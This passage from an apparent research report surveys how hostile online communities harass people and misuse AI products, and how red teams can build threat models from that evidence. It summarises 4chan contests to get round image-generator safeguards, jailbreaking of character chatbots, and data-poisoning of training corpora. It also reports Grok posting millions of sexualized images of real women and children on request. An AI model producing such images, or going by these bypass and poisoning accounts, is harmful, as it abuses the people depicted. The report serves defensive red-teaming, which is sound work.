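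Attackers may be easier to narrow down than victims. On Reddit, members of one community sometimes organize to disrupt another, which Ling and colleagues call brigading. Kumar and colleagues measured conflicts between Reddit communities in 2018 and found that a small number of communities started most of them. If that is true elsewhere, a developer would learn more from studying a few groups closely than from watching hundreds. But measuring conflicts within Reddit leaves out attacks that people plan in private or on other sites.

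### How a campaign against one person grows

Most raids are short. Networked harassment, in which many people harass one target while encouraging and informing one another, can last much longer. Take and colleagues (2024), in *Stoking the Flames*, analyzed 231 threads on Kiwi Farms to find out what keeps it going. They divide a campaign into three stages:

1. **Target introduction:** a member presents a person to the forum, with the beginnings of a story about them.
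2. **Network decision:** other members accept the story or turn it down.
3. **Network response:** members who have accepted it add to it.

Suppose a member starts a thread claiming that a woman who streams video games lied about an illness. The others may find her boring, in which case little happens. If they take an interest, one digs up an old photograph and another finds out where she works. Each discovery gives people another reason to contact her, and they post any reply she sends in the thread.

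Members added to the story in at least 80% of the threads. Take and colleagues call this process continuous narrative escalation, in which the group keeps adding information and the harassment gets worse as a result. If they are right, the person who starts a thread matters less than the people who answer it, and removing the first post after a few days would achieve little. The causal direction is less certain, because new stories may lead to more harassment, but heavy harassment also gives the forum more to write about.

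Asking for content to be removed can make harassment worse. Take and colleagues also studied 100 threads about takedown requests sent to the forum, and found that members used the requests as new material. Part of the problem, according to Light Blue Touchpaper's *How hate sites evade the censor*, is that the usual procedure requires people to complain to the site's operator first, and the operator of Kiwi Farms publishes the complaints.

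Something similar seems to have happened on Twitch. A developer of moderation software told Han and colleagues that the raids on one streamer began with a couple of men shouting slurs in his voice chat. He ended the stream immediately and deleted the recording. The developer said the men came back because they got such a strong reaction. This is one person's recollection, and neither study shows that the attackers would have stopped if their targets had not reacted.

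Harassment on Kiwi Farms also moved offline. In August 2022 a member falsely told police in London, Ontario, that a Canadian transgender activist had committed murders and was planning more. Making a false report to send armed police to someone's home is called swatting. Others then tracked, doxxed and threatened the activist and her family. She responded by campaigning publicly for technology companies to stop serving the forum.

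### What happened when companies dropped Kiwi Farms

*No Easy Way Out* (Vu, Hutchings and Anderson, 2023) tracks the campaign's results using a copy of the forum's roughly 10 million public posts from 2013 to the end of 2022. The campaign's main target was Cloudflare, which protected the forum from attacks that knock websites offline by flooding them with traffic. Cloudflare said at first that it would rather act on a court order than on popular opinion. But it dropped the forum on September 3, 2022, less than two weeks after the campaign began, saying there was an immediate threat to human life.

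Kiwi Farms moved to a Russian competitor, which dropped it two days later. Other suppliers then dropped it too, including some of the largest network operators in the world. The forum was completely down for about a week in September and another week in October, and then came back.

Cloudflare's decision immediately brought Kiwi Farms publicity. Searches for the forum rose sevenfold, and traffic to its websites doubled. When members couldn't reach the forum, many moved to its channels on the messaging app Telegram, then returned once the forum was working again. There was no noticeable move to its main rival, Lolcow Farm.

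By the end of 2022, the forum had about half as many posts, active users and visits as before. Vu and colleagues report that roughly 87% of casual users had left, but about half of the core members (the 9% of users who had written 80% of the posts) had stayed. The core members who stayed posted almost as often as before.

Those two percentages probably exaggerate the effect of the disruption. The researchers counted everyone who had posted since 2013, and many of them must have lost interest years earlier. The drop in daily activity is a better measure. The contrast between the two groups is still informative, although core members had been active longer on average, so they were more likely to be around in 2022 anyway.

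Nearly 1,500 newcomers also joined, some presumably because of the publicity. According to automated scores, the newcomers' posts were much more toxic than those of existing members for the first couple of weeks, then gradually became about the same.

Kiwi Farms survived partly because its operator cared more about the outcome than his opponents did. He and his staff posted 107 announcements on Telegram telling members where to find the site and what had gone wrong. They switched suppliers repeatedly and built some of their own protection. According to Light Blue Touchpaper, the operator also bought services through a series of shell companies. The campaign against the forum shrank on Twitter from nearly 900 tweets a day to fewer than 100 within a few weeks. The activist announced that the forum was dead and that she was moving on to the next campaign.

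Kiwi Farms operated mainly on the dark web from May to July 2023, and its return to the ordinary web that July was unstable. Platformer's *A return to Kiwi Farms*, published a year after Cloudflare decided to block the forum, described its resilience as a sign of the limits of this approach.

The effort failed to close the forum but made it much smaller, which earlier measures had not done. Visa, Mastercard and PayPal had all cut it off in 2016 without any lasting effect on its activity. Nobody knows whether fewer people were harassed. Vu and colleagues had no police reports or complaints from victims to compare, and a forum with half the posts could do just as much damage if its most committed members remained.

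Removal can work better when one company controls the whole service. Vu and colleagues cite studies in which bans on Reddit and Twitter reduced activity and toxicity, partly because banned users do not control the platform's servers. After Reddit banned a pro-Trump community, however, users who moved to their own website posted less, but their posts were more toxic. The operator of an independent forum can also restore everything from a backup, so Vu and colleagues doubt that orders against individual suppliers will do much unless the authorities can stop the people who maintain the site.

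An AI company can close the accounts of people who misuse its product, as Reddit can, but it can't control the forum where they meet and exchange information.

### Opportunity, moral anger and leaders

Zoombombers mostly wanted an easy target, and almost any class would do. *Understanding the Phases and Themes of Coordinated Online Aggression Attacks* (2024) likewise describes Zoombombing as primarily a crime of opportunity. Morally motivated harassment, by contrast, targets a particular person. Somebody accuses that person of breaking a rule the group cares about, and an account with many followers often repeats the accusation. The followers then send abuse that they believe the target deserves, which also shows the rest of the group whose side they are on. People do this on both the left and the right. The targets often say less in public afterward, which is what the group wanted.

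An attacker who wants ten minutes of fun will probably give up or look for another meeting if the first is hard to enter, but one who believes that a woman deserves punishment has a reason to keep trying. Four of the seven streamers in the Twitch study described the raids as part of a wider campaign across several services. One said that people on a mission to harm you "look for whatever they can to access you". A safeguard that stops people looking for fun may just send those who want to punish someone to a different product.

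In practice the motives overlap. Han and colleagues saw both hatred and a desire for attention in the Twitch raids. Kiwi Farms members say they target people for laughs, but they also assemble a case against them. Testers who give their imaginary attacker a single motive would be simplifying quite a lot.

Groups also differ in how much they depend on leaders. Nobody on 4chan can give orders, so someone calling for an attack can only make the target sound appealing, and nearly half of the opening calls for Zoombombing got no answer. Kiwi Farms members also decide for themselves whom to pursue, but they rely on one determined operator to keep the site running. In morally motivated harassment, the owner of a popular account can set off an attack without asking for one, which makes it hard to say who is responsible.

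A seemingly leaderless crowd may also be very few people. Almost all the automated accounts that Han and colleagues found on Twitch had names that looked machine-generated, and most appeared in only one channel. One channel received messages from 222 of them. The researchers think a single person or group probably created and controlled many of these accounts. Counting accounts is therefore a bad way to estimate the size of a hostile community, and a service that waits for signs of a large group may miss someone working alone.

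With or without leaders, attackers learn from the defenses they meet. Twitch volunteers used to join the chat servers where people organized raids and report those servers to the company that ran the chat service. The organizers noticed and began screening new members. Meanwhile, volunteers were building and updating software to block the raids. One program, written by a developer who occasionally streamed, was running on more than 55,000 channels within about two months. Streamers complained that Twitch responded much more slowly. Twitch did not release a similar emergency control until November 2022, more than a year after the worst of the raids.

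### Patterns a red team could use

Hostile communities behave predictably enough for a red team to learn from, but less predictably than a short list of patterns might imply. Most of the patterns below come from one or two sites. The data on raids and the removal of Kiwi Farms dates from 2016 to 2022, before most people had access to capable AI tools.

| Regularity | Evidence | Known exceptions and gaps |
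|---|---|---|
| Raids often start with a link and a brief public call | Hine and colleagues on /pol/; Ling and colleagues on 4chan and Twitter | 46 of 100 opening calls got no reply, and researchers cannot see private planning |
| Raids are quick and improvised | 208 of 218 calls for Zoombombing concerned a meeting in progress; most measured Twitch raids lasted under 16 seconds | Some streamers described attacks that lasted hours or came back for weeks |
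| Insiders help attackers get into closed spaces | Insiders made an estimated 164 of the 218 calls for Zoombombing | The Twitter figure relies heavily on passwords; public videos and streams need no insider |
| Attackers find targets through visible topics and labels | Mariconti and colleagues on YouTube titles and tags; Han and colleagues on Twitch tags | Most videos flagged as likely targets escaped; abuse on Twitch often didn't match the streamer's identity |
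| A few communities start most conflicts | Kumar and colleagues on Reddit | The finding covers only conflicts between Reddit communities |
| The group builds the case against a target | Members added to the story in at least 80% of 231 Kiwi Farms threads | One forum; more harassment may also produce more stories |
| Complaints become new material | Take and colleagues on 100 threads about takedown requests | Nobody has shown that silence protects the target |
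| Attackers respond to new safeguards | Operation Google; passwords in calls for Zoombombing; screening by Twitch raiders | Operation Google had almost no visible reach on Twitter |
| A forum shrinks after companies drop it, but committed members return | Vu and colleagues on Kiwi Farms | Earlier sanctions had no lasting effect on activity; the effect on victims is unknown |

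## What hostile communities have done with AI systems

The raids that researchers measured between 2016 and 2022 required little more than a link and some willing people. To abuse others with an AI product, someone must first get it to produce something harmful, either by getting past its safeguards or by finding a product that has none. Members of hostile communities have done both for several years, and they have left enough posts for us to compare them with raiders.

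### The Taylor Swift contests

In January 2024, AI-made sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift spread across X. Graphika, a company that analyzes social networks, traced them to 4chan. According to CBS News' *Fake and graphic images of Taylor Swift started with AI challenge*, members there were playing a sort of game to see whether they could make lewd and sometimes violent pictures of famous women. Posters in one thread encouraged people to get around the safeguards of several image generators, including OpenAI's DALL-E and Microsoft Designer. OpenAI said the Swift images did not come from ChatGPT or its API. Microsoft said it was still investigating and had strengthened its safety systems.

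The Taylor Swift deepfakes appeared on 4chan in early January, then spread to Telegram and later to X, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Taylor Swift Deepfakes Originated From AI Challenge, Report Says*. One of them stayed on X for 17 hours and drew more than 45 million views. Anyone reading the 4chan board would have had perhaps two weeks' warning. They would also have learned that Swift was not the group's most frequent target, so blocking her name would have protected her but would not have stopped the group from making images of other women.

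Beating the filter was the point. Graphika said that members treated new restrictions as one more obstacle to defeat.

The contests are in the past, and the image generators of early 2024 and the phrases that fooled them are out of date, but the group has adapted. In *Abusing Athletes*, Graphika's López G. found 4chan users making sexual images of five female athletes during the 2026 Winter Olympics, using models that they ran on their own computers. She attributes the change partly to stricter moderation by the mainstream products and partly to easier access to other tools. Members also shared small files that adjust an image model to reproduce one person's appearance. Anyone who has such a file can keep making pictures of that person, and no company can stop them by closing an account.

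### How people learn to make abusive images

*It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest account of these forums and covers the period between the two episodes. The researchers collected 282,154 comments from 4chan and 78,308 submissions from Reddit, all posted between June 9 and November 21, 2025. The 4chan comments came from a discussion of synthetic intimate imagery that members restarted about five times a day. The Reddit submissions came from six communities devoted to AI-made pornography. The researchers worked only with text and never viewed the images.

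Two of the researchers labeled 400 4chan posts by hand, and the team then trained software to label the rest. The software identified a poster's role fairly well, scoring 0.85 out of 1 on a measure that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. It did worse at identifying what the poster was doing in a post, scoring 0.68. A single post could count under several roles.

| Role | What the person does | What the researchers counted |
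|---|---|---|
| Socializer | Chats and reacts to what others share | More than three-quarters of 4chan comments |
| Creator | Makes and posts images | 80,856 comments on 4chan |
| Requester | Asks for images, tools or help | 26,523 requests on 4chan |
| Educator | Shares guides, answers questions and solves problems | 3,659 comments on 4chan, or 1.3% |
| Veteran | Has been around for a long time and discusses the group itself | About 8% of 4chan comments |
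| Promoter | Advertises commercial apps that undress people in photos | 1,021 Reddit users who posted referral links |

Only 62 of 17,702 requests for an image got a reply containing one. More requesters probably got what they wanted, because a creator could have posted the picture without replying to the request. Even so, most people who wanted an image had a reason to learn how to make it or to pay for an app.

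Educators posted tutorials, helped beginners fix errors and kept collections of links, which members reposted whenever the discussion restarted. The guides led to 156 files for reproducing the likenesses of 141 famous women, and the researchers found none for men. When one member asked how to make pictures of people he knew, another told him to follow the same guide and said he had already done this with every girl he knew. Anyone who wanted to target a classmate could therefore use what members had learned from making images of celebrities.

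The study's best-known figure, that 56.3% of people who became creators had interacted with an educator first, is based on only 71 people. More than 95% of the 4chan comments were anonymous, so the researchers could follow only the 391 users who had chosen a name. Of these, 172 posted images, and 71 of them had started out in another role. Forty of those 71 had interacted with an educator before posting their first image.

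Teaching is only one possible explanation for this association. People who post a lot are more likely to meet an educator and may also be more likely to try making images. Separating these explanations would require knowing how many users talked to educators and never made anything. Medeiros and colleagues suggest that 56.3% may be too low, since people who became creators before June 2025 don't count as having changed roles. Leaving them out makes the number of new creators too low, but the share who had met an educator could be too high or too low.

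The finding still supports red-teaming with an imaginary attacker who has modest skills and a patient helper. A tester who gives up after three refusals poorly represents someone who can ask a forum for advice and try again.

The rewards differed between the two sites. On 4chan, people who made the images earned praise. In *High risk, small platforms*, Oehmig (2026) studied 7,616 posts from December 2025 to early March 2026 and found 777 uses of "wizard" or its short form, the members' term for these creators. Some requesters offered "praise and adoration" for a picture, or presented the woman as a test of the creator's skill. Oehmig found the posts by searching for words such as "nudify", so her counts describe conversations about these images, not 4chan as a whole.

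Members also thought more of people who did the work themselves. In Medeiros and colleagues' data, about 90% of reactions to a shared model file were positive, while 30% of reactions to links to commercial undressing apps were negative.

On Reddit, the reward was free use of those apps, which companies gave as credits to users who brought in customers. Two-thirds of the people who mentioned an app also posted a referral link. One post about an undressing bot collected more than 380 replies with such links, some probably from automated accounts. In October 2025 the company behind the most-mentioned app reserved the right to cancel credits, and mentions of the app soon dropped. Some users switched to other apps, but the episode suggests that promotion depends heavily on the rewards companies offer.

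### Propaganda and character chatbots

Other groups have used AI to make propaganda. In *The Ethics of Generative AI in Anonymous Spaces*, Gaba and De Cristofaro (2025) looked for AI-made images associated with /pol/, 4chan's politics board, from April to July 2024. They identified 66 among 900 images. Of these, 46 showed recognizable figures, 19 had racist elements, 19 were antisemitic and six used Nazi imagery, with some images in more than one category. One imitated the poster for a children's film to mock Jewish families, and a tester checking only for swastikas and slurs could easily miss it.

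However, the percentages are weak evidence about the board, because more than 800 of the 900 images came from an X account that reposted 4chan material and only about 100 came directly from 4chan. Whoever ran the account probably picked the most shocking images.

Character chatbots attracted a wider range of communities. On some websites, people with no technical knowledge can write a personality for a chatbot and publish it in minutes. For its 2025 report *Character Flaws*, Graphika searched five of these sites for characters that sexualized minors, encouraged eating disorders or self-harm, or promoted violent extremism. It also studied popular posts from eight Reddit communities and material from 4chan, Discord, X and Tumblr.

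The researchers found two kinds of community behind the chatbots: online groups that encourage eating disorders or self-harm, and fan communities for serial killers and mass murderers. Both existed long before the technology and used chatbots to do more of what they already did. For example, members of eating-disorder groups built "buddies" that used the group's slang. When an analyst told one of these bots that she was on a 48-hour fast, it replied enthusiastically that it was fasting too.

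The second kind of community formed around the technology itself. Its members wanted sexual role-play and worked together to get past the safeguards that prevented it. They held competitions, took commissions and polled one another for ideas, much as 4chan members had done with images. Many on Reddit thought role-play with characters who appeared to be minors went too far, while people on one 4chan board showed little concern.

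Graphika counted more than 10,000 chatbots that sexualized minors, nearly all of them on a single site. No site had more than 50 violent extremist characters, and these seemed to be the work of individuals. A developer who looked at the most alarming example of each and assumed both were equally common would misjudge where the problem was.

The eating-disorder groups also complicate the idea of a hostile community, because their members mostly hurt themselves. The person misusing the chatbot is also the victim, so a threat model with separate rows for attacker and victim would need to list the same person in both. Someone who knew these groups could have predicted the "buddies" fairly easily, because members had long looked to each other for the same encouragement.

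### Grok

The largest known case of this kind of abuse took almost no technical skill. X users can ask Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to alter a photo, and Grok posts the result publicly. In late December 2025, people began asking it to undress women and children in photos or put them in bikinis. Interest rose sharply on December 31, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini.

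*Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reported that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from December 31 to January 8, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days. The New York Times used AI models to examine 525,000 of the images, had people check a selection, and estimated that at least 1.8 million of the total were sexualized images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used a random sample of 20,000 to estimate the number at just over 3 million.

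The estimates differ partly because the two groups counted different things. The Center included men and children, counted anyone in swimwear or underwear, and covered two more days. Neither figure measures consent directly, and some people may have asked for pictures of themselves. But even the lower estimate is far higher than anything the specialist forums produced. At its peak in 2023, one of the largest websites for fake pornography of real people hosted 43,000 videos.

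News reports disagree about whether Grok was producing 6,700 sexualized images an hour or a day. The number comes from deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh, who analyzed 24 hours of the Grok account's posts. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) gives her result as about 6,700 an hour, or roughly 160,000 a day. The hourly figure fits the Times estimate, which works out at about 200,000 images a day.

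It is harder to establish who was making the requests. The best evidence is a small sample in *Grok'd*, by the Centre for Information Resilience (CIR), a British nonprofit that investigates online abuse. Its analysts collected 1,625 requests made during one hour on January 7. Of these, 72% concerned women, and nearly all of those were sexual. Requests about men more often aimed to humiliate them, for example by making them look fat or dressing them as terrorists.

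More than half of the requests used similar or repeated wording, and dozens were nearly identical, so people were evidently copying one another. Because both the requests and the pictures were public, users could see which wording had worked without joining a forum or asking an educator. CIR took the repetition in requests about men as a sign of coordinated harassment. That may be right, but thousands of strangers copying what they had just seen would produce much the same repetition. The sample contains no direct evidence that users coached one another the way 4chan's educators did.

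CIR also says that prolific accounts produced a substantial part of the abuse, but gives no percentage. Only six of the 20 most active accounts had joined in 2025, though its analysts had expected them to be new accounts set up for the purpose. Those with a known location were spread across countries including the United States, Argentina, Egypt, Indonesia, India and Spain. This looks much more like ordinary users around the world trying an open feature than the work of a subculture. However, the analysts found the requests by keyword over a single hour, so they could have missed a small organized group.

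Any tester who asked Grok to undress a stranger would have found this problem without field research. Research on hostile communities could have given early warning that people were already interested. Grok accounted for 12.9% of the mentions of AI models in the 4chan discussions that Medeiros and colleagues studied, which ended more than a month before the surge. In October 2025, one member told another that Grok and Meta's AI could still make fake images of celebrities. Mentions don't show how often people succeeded. The researchers didn't publish their analysis until November 2026, so a developer would have had to watch the forum itself to get the warning in time.

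Someone who knew about the forum still would not have predicted the scale, which was due to three things: the tool was inside a huge social network, its output was public, and the network's owner joined in.

X limited image creation on the network to paying users on January 8, which greatly reduced the number of images. On January 9, CIR's analysts needed only 15 minutes to find ways that users were getting around the safeguards. The following week, X said it would stop Grok's account from making pictures of real people in revealing clothing. On January 22, Conger and colleagues reported that the account was mostly ignoring requests for bikinis but still putting women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Grok's app and website still let people make sexual images in private.

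### Talk and use on cybercrime forums

Members of cybercrime forums talk about AI a great deal, but that doesn't necessarily mean they depend on it. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime*, tried to find out how forum members used it. From an archive of more than 100 million posts, they selected 97,895 threads that mentioned AI and began between November 2022 and December 2025. They coded about 3,200 of these by hand, and one researcher read more than 20,000 further discussions.

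Much of the early excitement was about "dark AI", chatbots that sellers advertised as having no safeguards. Members begged for free access, speculated about the future and posted conversations in which a bot discussed crime in general terms. The researchers found no significant evidence that beginners were learning from these bots or using them to make working tools. People who said they had developed one widely reported product eventually admitted it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT".

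Most of the uses that did catch on were dull. Members filled websites with generated text to earn advertising money, ran fake social media accounts and wrote messages for romance scams. Experienced programmers saved time on ordinary code. When the researchers extended the study to July 2026, they found that many more members had started coding with Anthropic's Claude, again mostly for general tasks. Beginners complained that they couldn't get anything useful from it.

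Safeguards on the mainstream chatbots seemed to help. From late 2024, members found them increasingly hard to get around, and a method that worked usually lasted a few days or a week. Many turned to models they could run themselves, which were slower and less capable. Newcomers also wanted company as much as information. They came to the forums to learn from other people and be accepted by them, which a chatbot could not offer.

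In 2023 one seller on these forums charged a dollar for an AI-made nude of any woman a customer chose. Hughes and colleagues suggest that developers could track such prices to see how well safeguards are working. If people have to pay a specialist, the safeguards are at least making these images harder to get. In early January 2026, sexualized images on X were free, which by this measure suggests that the safeguards there were weak.

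The researchers had an AI model choose some of the threads, and it picked long discussions of AI-assisted coding. Random samples contained far more about spam and small-time fraud, so the model's selection alone would have given a very different picture of the forums. A red team that searches only for the attack it already has in mind could be misled in the same way.

These results describe people who post on open forums. Professional criminals and state-backed groups may be getting much more out of AI without saying so. Hughes and colleagues reply that real success would have led someone to sell tools or lessons on the forums, as happened with earlier techniques. That is reasonable, but it relies on an absence of evidence. It also concerns what forum members do, which can lag well behind what the models can do.

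### Attacks on training data

Some online groups attack AI developers themselves. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) covers 931,640 posts from 25 Reddit communities between November 2022 and June 2026. Four discuss AI in general, and the other 21 exist to oppose it, defend it or argue about it. Toxic posts made up 30.0% of posts in those 21 communities, compared with 4.4% in the general ones. Much of the abuse was between supporters and opponents of AI. In communities that support AI, 67.2% of toxic posts attacked people who oppose it.

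Many of the opponents are artists who object to companies using their work without permission, and much of what they discuss is defensive, so it would be unfair to call all opponents hostile. Zhang and colleagues found 3,312 posts about concrete action against AI. In the 21 partisan communities, 55.8% of these posts concerned training data or its collection. The most common method was image cloaking, which makes small changes to a picture so that a model learns the wrong thing from it. Only 4.6% of all the posts about action involved data poisoning, which here mostly meant feeding false text or faulty code to the programs that gather training data.

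The 55.8% figure is probably too high. The researchers searched mainly for the names of known tools, and their own checks showed that these searches missed most actions that involve no tool, such as opting out of data collection.

Among members of the same community who posted equally often, those who discussed taking action were less likely than others to write toxic posts, so a company that looked for saboteurs among its angriest critics would mostly be watching the wrong people.

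One data-poisoning service depended heavily on a single developer, who wrote more than half of the posts in its Reddit community. The researchers checked a sample of the service's code and found errors in about two-thirds of it. Yet 93.6% of the service's code passed a public set of filters for training data, almost the same rate as ordinary code from the web. The researchers also found 564 different documents from this service and two similar tools in Common Crawl, a public web archive that many AI developers use. One page was also in a published training dataset.

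That is tiny compared with the whole archive. Zhang and colleagues cite research in which 250 poisoned documents were enough to give a language model a hidden weakness, but the researchers had designed those documents for that purpose. A service that produces assorted mistakes may have much less effect.

The goal resembles that of Operation Google, 4chan's 2016 attempt to corrupt comment filters, and of the attack on Microsoft's Tay. Unlike those campaigns, the service doesn't need a crowd to keep running, and testers who only send prompts to a finished model are unlikely to notice its effects. Developers would have to look for them while still collecting data, which supports Majumdar and colleagues' argument for red teaming at earlier stages.

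### Which habits carried over

The habit these communities most clearly carried over to AI is adapting to new restrictions. In May 2025, Civitai, a website for sharing AI image models, removed models of real people, and 4chan members began exchanging those models through file-sharing services. A year later, 4chan closed the board where people requested sexual images, and a US law began penalizing platforms that ignored victims' requests to remove such images. Open Measures' *4chan Users Are Sharing Tools and Tips for Homebrewing AI Deepfake Porn* describes growing interest in image-making on the site's technology board that summer, partly from people who wanted to make sexual images. Its counts start on May 20, so they don't show how common such talk was before then.

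As with Kiwi Farms, restrictions still hindered the groups somewhat. Two months after Civitai's decision, a 4chan member complained that he couldn't find files for two of the women he was looking for.

Calls for help also went unanswered, as they often did in Zoombombing. A few people did much of the posting. In the 4chan imagery discussions, ten users wrote 66% of the posts made under a name, though the anonymous majority may have behaved differently. For Grok, nobody has published how much of the activity came from the most active accounts.

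Communities still chose targets from whatever was getting attention, such as the Olympics. Insiders still mattered too, but instead of giving Zoombombers the link to a class, as students had, they supplied photos of people they knew and asked for fake nudes. Oehmig found requests about acquaintances and relatives, including one from someone who wanted pictures of a woman and her daughter to get back at the husband. Medeiros and colleagues identified only 1,259 comments aimed at private individuals, less than half a percent of the total, but the discussion they studied was mainly about celebrities, so it would be a poor basis for estimating the danger to everyone else.

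4chan's image-makers worked more slowly than raiders and improvised less, running contests for weeks and maintaining guides for months. They also had less need to build a case against a target. On Kiwi Farms, a target had to have a story that interested other members, while in the image forums a photo was often enough. Some posters still claimed that women who put pictures of themselves online had consented or deserved it. None of these studies followed the women afterward, so it is unclear how often an image led to doxxing or a longer campaign.

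The biggest change is that abuse no longer requires a group. Hostile communities still find weaknesses early and teach others to exploit them, but Grok users learned what to type by reading the replies under a photo.

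## Turning field research into a threat model

Hostile communities share methods and adapt to restrictions. To use this knowledge in testing, someone has to turn it into specific attacks on a particular product and decide which ones are worth the testers' time.

AI red teams seldom build their threat models carefully. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, complain that many teams leave their threat models unstated, speculate about attackers without evidence, or ignore easier ways of getting the same result, such as a web search. They recommend building attacker profiles from intelligence and records of how people use the system, and updating the profiles often.

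Vague threat models also waste effort. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined six exercises and found that developers often set broad goals, hoping for varied attacks. But some testers with little time kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce.

European banks already have a more careful procedure. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) governs tests in which hired attackers try to break into a financial firm's live systems. Beforehand, an outside intelligence provider typically spends about four weeks studying the firm and the people likely to attack it. Under the European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Targeted Threat Intelligence Report Guidance* (2025), the provider ranks attackers by intent and capability, gives evidence for their motives and explains why it left others out. It then writes at least three scenarios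 that run from the attacker's first move to the damage. The simulated attack lasts at least 12 weeks.

An AI developer can borrow the procedure banks use, but not their list of attackers. Banks worry mainly about criminal gangs and hostile states attacking the bank itself. A hostile community may not want money, and it may use an AI product to hurt someone who has never heard of the product.

### What existing methods leave out

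Software engineers have many methods for writing threat models. *Threat Modeling* (Shevchenko, Chick and colleagues, 2018) summarizes twelve and describes one, STRIDE, as the most mature. Engineers using STRIDE draw a diagram of how data moves through a system. For each part, they ask whether someone could impersonate a user, tamper with data, deny having done something, read private information, make the service unavailable or gain permissions they shouldn't have.

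These questions would help the makers of a photo editor protect users' private albums, but they wouldn't do much about a man who uploads a stranger's public photo and asks for a humiliating version of it. He uses his own account, and the software does what he tells it to.

In another method, Persona non Grata, analysts imagine an attacker and work out his motives, goals, skills and likely misuse of the system. Mead (2018), in *Adventures in Threat Modeling*, gives the example of "Mike", a contractor who releases raw sewage into parks and rivers after a town refuses to hire him. She based him on a man convicted of a similar crime in Queensland, Australia. Mike is a believable attacker, but he works alone, with nobody to teach him, praise him or carry on when he gives up.

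A third method, Security Cards, uses a deck of 42 cards to get people talking about possible attacks. The cards cover motives such as self-promotion and resources such as inside knowledge, so a team might well discuss groups. But none of the deck's categories concerns how attackers teach or reward one another.

Mead and her colleagues compared the three methods in a study of more than 250 people, from beginners to professionals, who worked in teams on an aircraft maintenance app and a drone. Teams using Security Cards found the most types of threat, but their results varied a lot. Persona non Grata gave the most consistent results but covered a narrower range. Building tests around hostile communities carries a similar risk, because focusing on particular attackers can make a team overlook everyone else.

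Newer methods designed for AI have a similar gap. In *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tried three of them on a small company's system for reading customers' emails and writing market reports. The methods found technical threats such as data poisoning, but seven members of the company's development team rated each method lowest on finding threats that involve people as well as technology. The two methods that name possible attackers scored slightly better on this than the third. The evidence is thin because the seven had only read a report on the results and had not used the methods themselves.

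Some security researchers start with the people at risk. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) cites threat models based on interviews with journalists, immigrants and survivors of intimate partner violence. *Create an environment that protects women, rather than selling anxiety!* (2026), a study of young Chinese women living alone, draws on earlier work that treats danger as a product of social norms, everyday technology and limits on where victims can turn for help. A team testing a photo editor might ask how a woman without an account can report a picture of herself if only account holders can see the report button.

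### A taxonomy of harassment

A team also needs a way to check that it hasn't forgotten a whole type of abuse. Thomas, Akhawe and colleagues, in *SoK*, reviewed more than 150 research papers and news stories about online hate and harassment and sorted the attacks along three axes:

- **Audience:** whether the attacker means the target to see the attack, and whether he means other people to see it.
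- **Medium:** whether the attack needs text, images or other media.
- **Capability:** whether the attacker has to deceive an audience, deceive an authority such as the police, amplify the attack (for example, by getting many people to join in), or have privileged access to information, an account or a device.

The answers produce seven classes of attack.

| Class | What defines it | Example |
|---|---|---|
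| Toxic content | Uses media and needs no special capability | Bullying, hate speech |
| Content leakage | Shows an audience material that took privileged access to get | Doxxing, leaking intimate photos |
| Overloading | Needs amplification to overwhelm the target | Raids |
| False reporting | Deceives an authority | Swatting |
| Impersonation | Uses media to deceive an audience about the target | Fake profiles, synthetic pornography |
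| Surveillance | Needs only privileged access | Tracking a partner's phone |
| Lockout and control | Uses privileged access to interfere with the target's life | Locking someone out of an account |

For an AI developer, the capability axis is the most useful because it helps a team work out which capabilities an attacker would no longer need with a new product. Someone who wants to leak a real intimate photo first has to get hold of it, but someone with an image generator can make a fake one from a public holiday photo.

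The taxonomy is older than today's image generators and fits them imperfectly. Thomas and colleagues class synthetic pornography as impersonation, which requires deceiving an audience, but 4chan's image-makers and their audience know the pictures are fake. A developer who relied on the definition might think a visible "made with AI" label solved the problem, even though the people depicted would still be humiliated.

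When Han and colleagues applied the same axes to the hate raids on Twitch, they also had to mention two things the axes don't cover: heavy automation and a campaign that lasted for months.

Thomas and colleagues point out that security teams can often stop cybercrime by cutting off the money, but people who harass others out of hatred or for control have no income to cut off. Exceptions include the Reddit users who advertised undressing apps in return for credits. Usually, though, the reward is status or the target's distress, so a threat model has to record what members get out of taking part. The taxonomy classifies attacks rather than the groups behind them, so information about the groups has to come from field research.

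### The procedure

A team can get from field research to a list of tests in six steps:

1. List what the product newly allows people to do, including anything that results from combining features. Compare each ability with what people can already do elsewhere.
2. Find communities with a motive to use those abilities or to attack the product. Write down which communities the team left out, and why.
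3. Record each community's roles, rewards, triggers, usual targets, resources and reaction to being blocked. Give a source and a date for every entry.
4. Write scenarios that start with a trigger and continue past the first block to what members do next.
5. Rank the scenarios by how likely they are and how much harm they would do.
6. State in advance what would prove each scenario wrong.

### An invented photo editor

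Suppose a company is about to release a new version of a photo editor. The product, the communities and all the numbers here are invented.

Users upload a picture and type the change they want. The new version keeps a face recognizable even after large changes. It also has a public gallery where anyone can see a picture, read the instructions that produced it and apply them to another photo. An account is free and requires only an email address.

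The team therefore lists four things a user can do: make a convincing picture of a real person from one photo, show it to strangers, copy instructions that worked for somebody else, and return with a new account after a ban. The last two are easy to miss because they appear in the company's feature list as "community gallery" and "quick sign-up". ADL, an American organization that fights antisemitism, interviewed targets of online hate and found that harassers often exploited such features, including anonymity.

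People who run image models on their own computers gain little from the editor. It matters more to those who lack the skill or patience to do that, and to anyone who wants an audience.

The team then picks a forum that trades sexual images of women and a community that collects material about people its members dislike. It considers a group of artists who discuss poisoning training data, but leaves it out because the company doesn't train on uploaded pictures. The team records this reason in its notes so that someone can see the decision needs review if the policy changes.

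| What the team records | Image-trading forum | Harassment forum |
|---|---|---|
| Roles | A few members make pictures and write guides; most ask and comment | One member introduces a target; others look for material |
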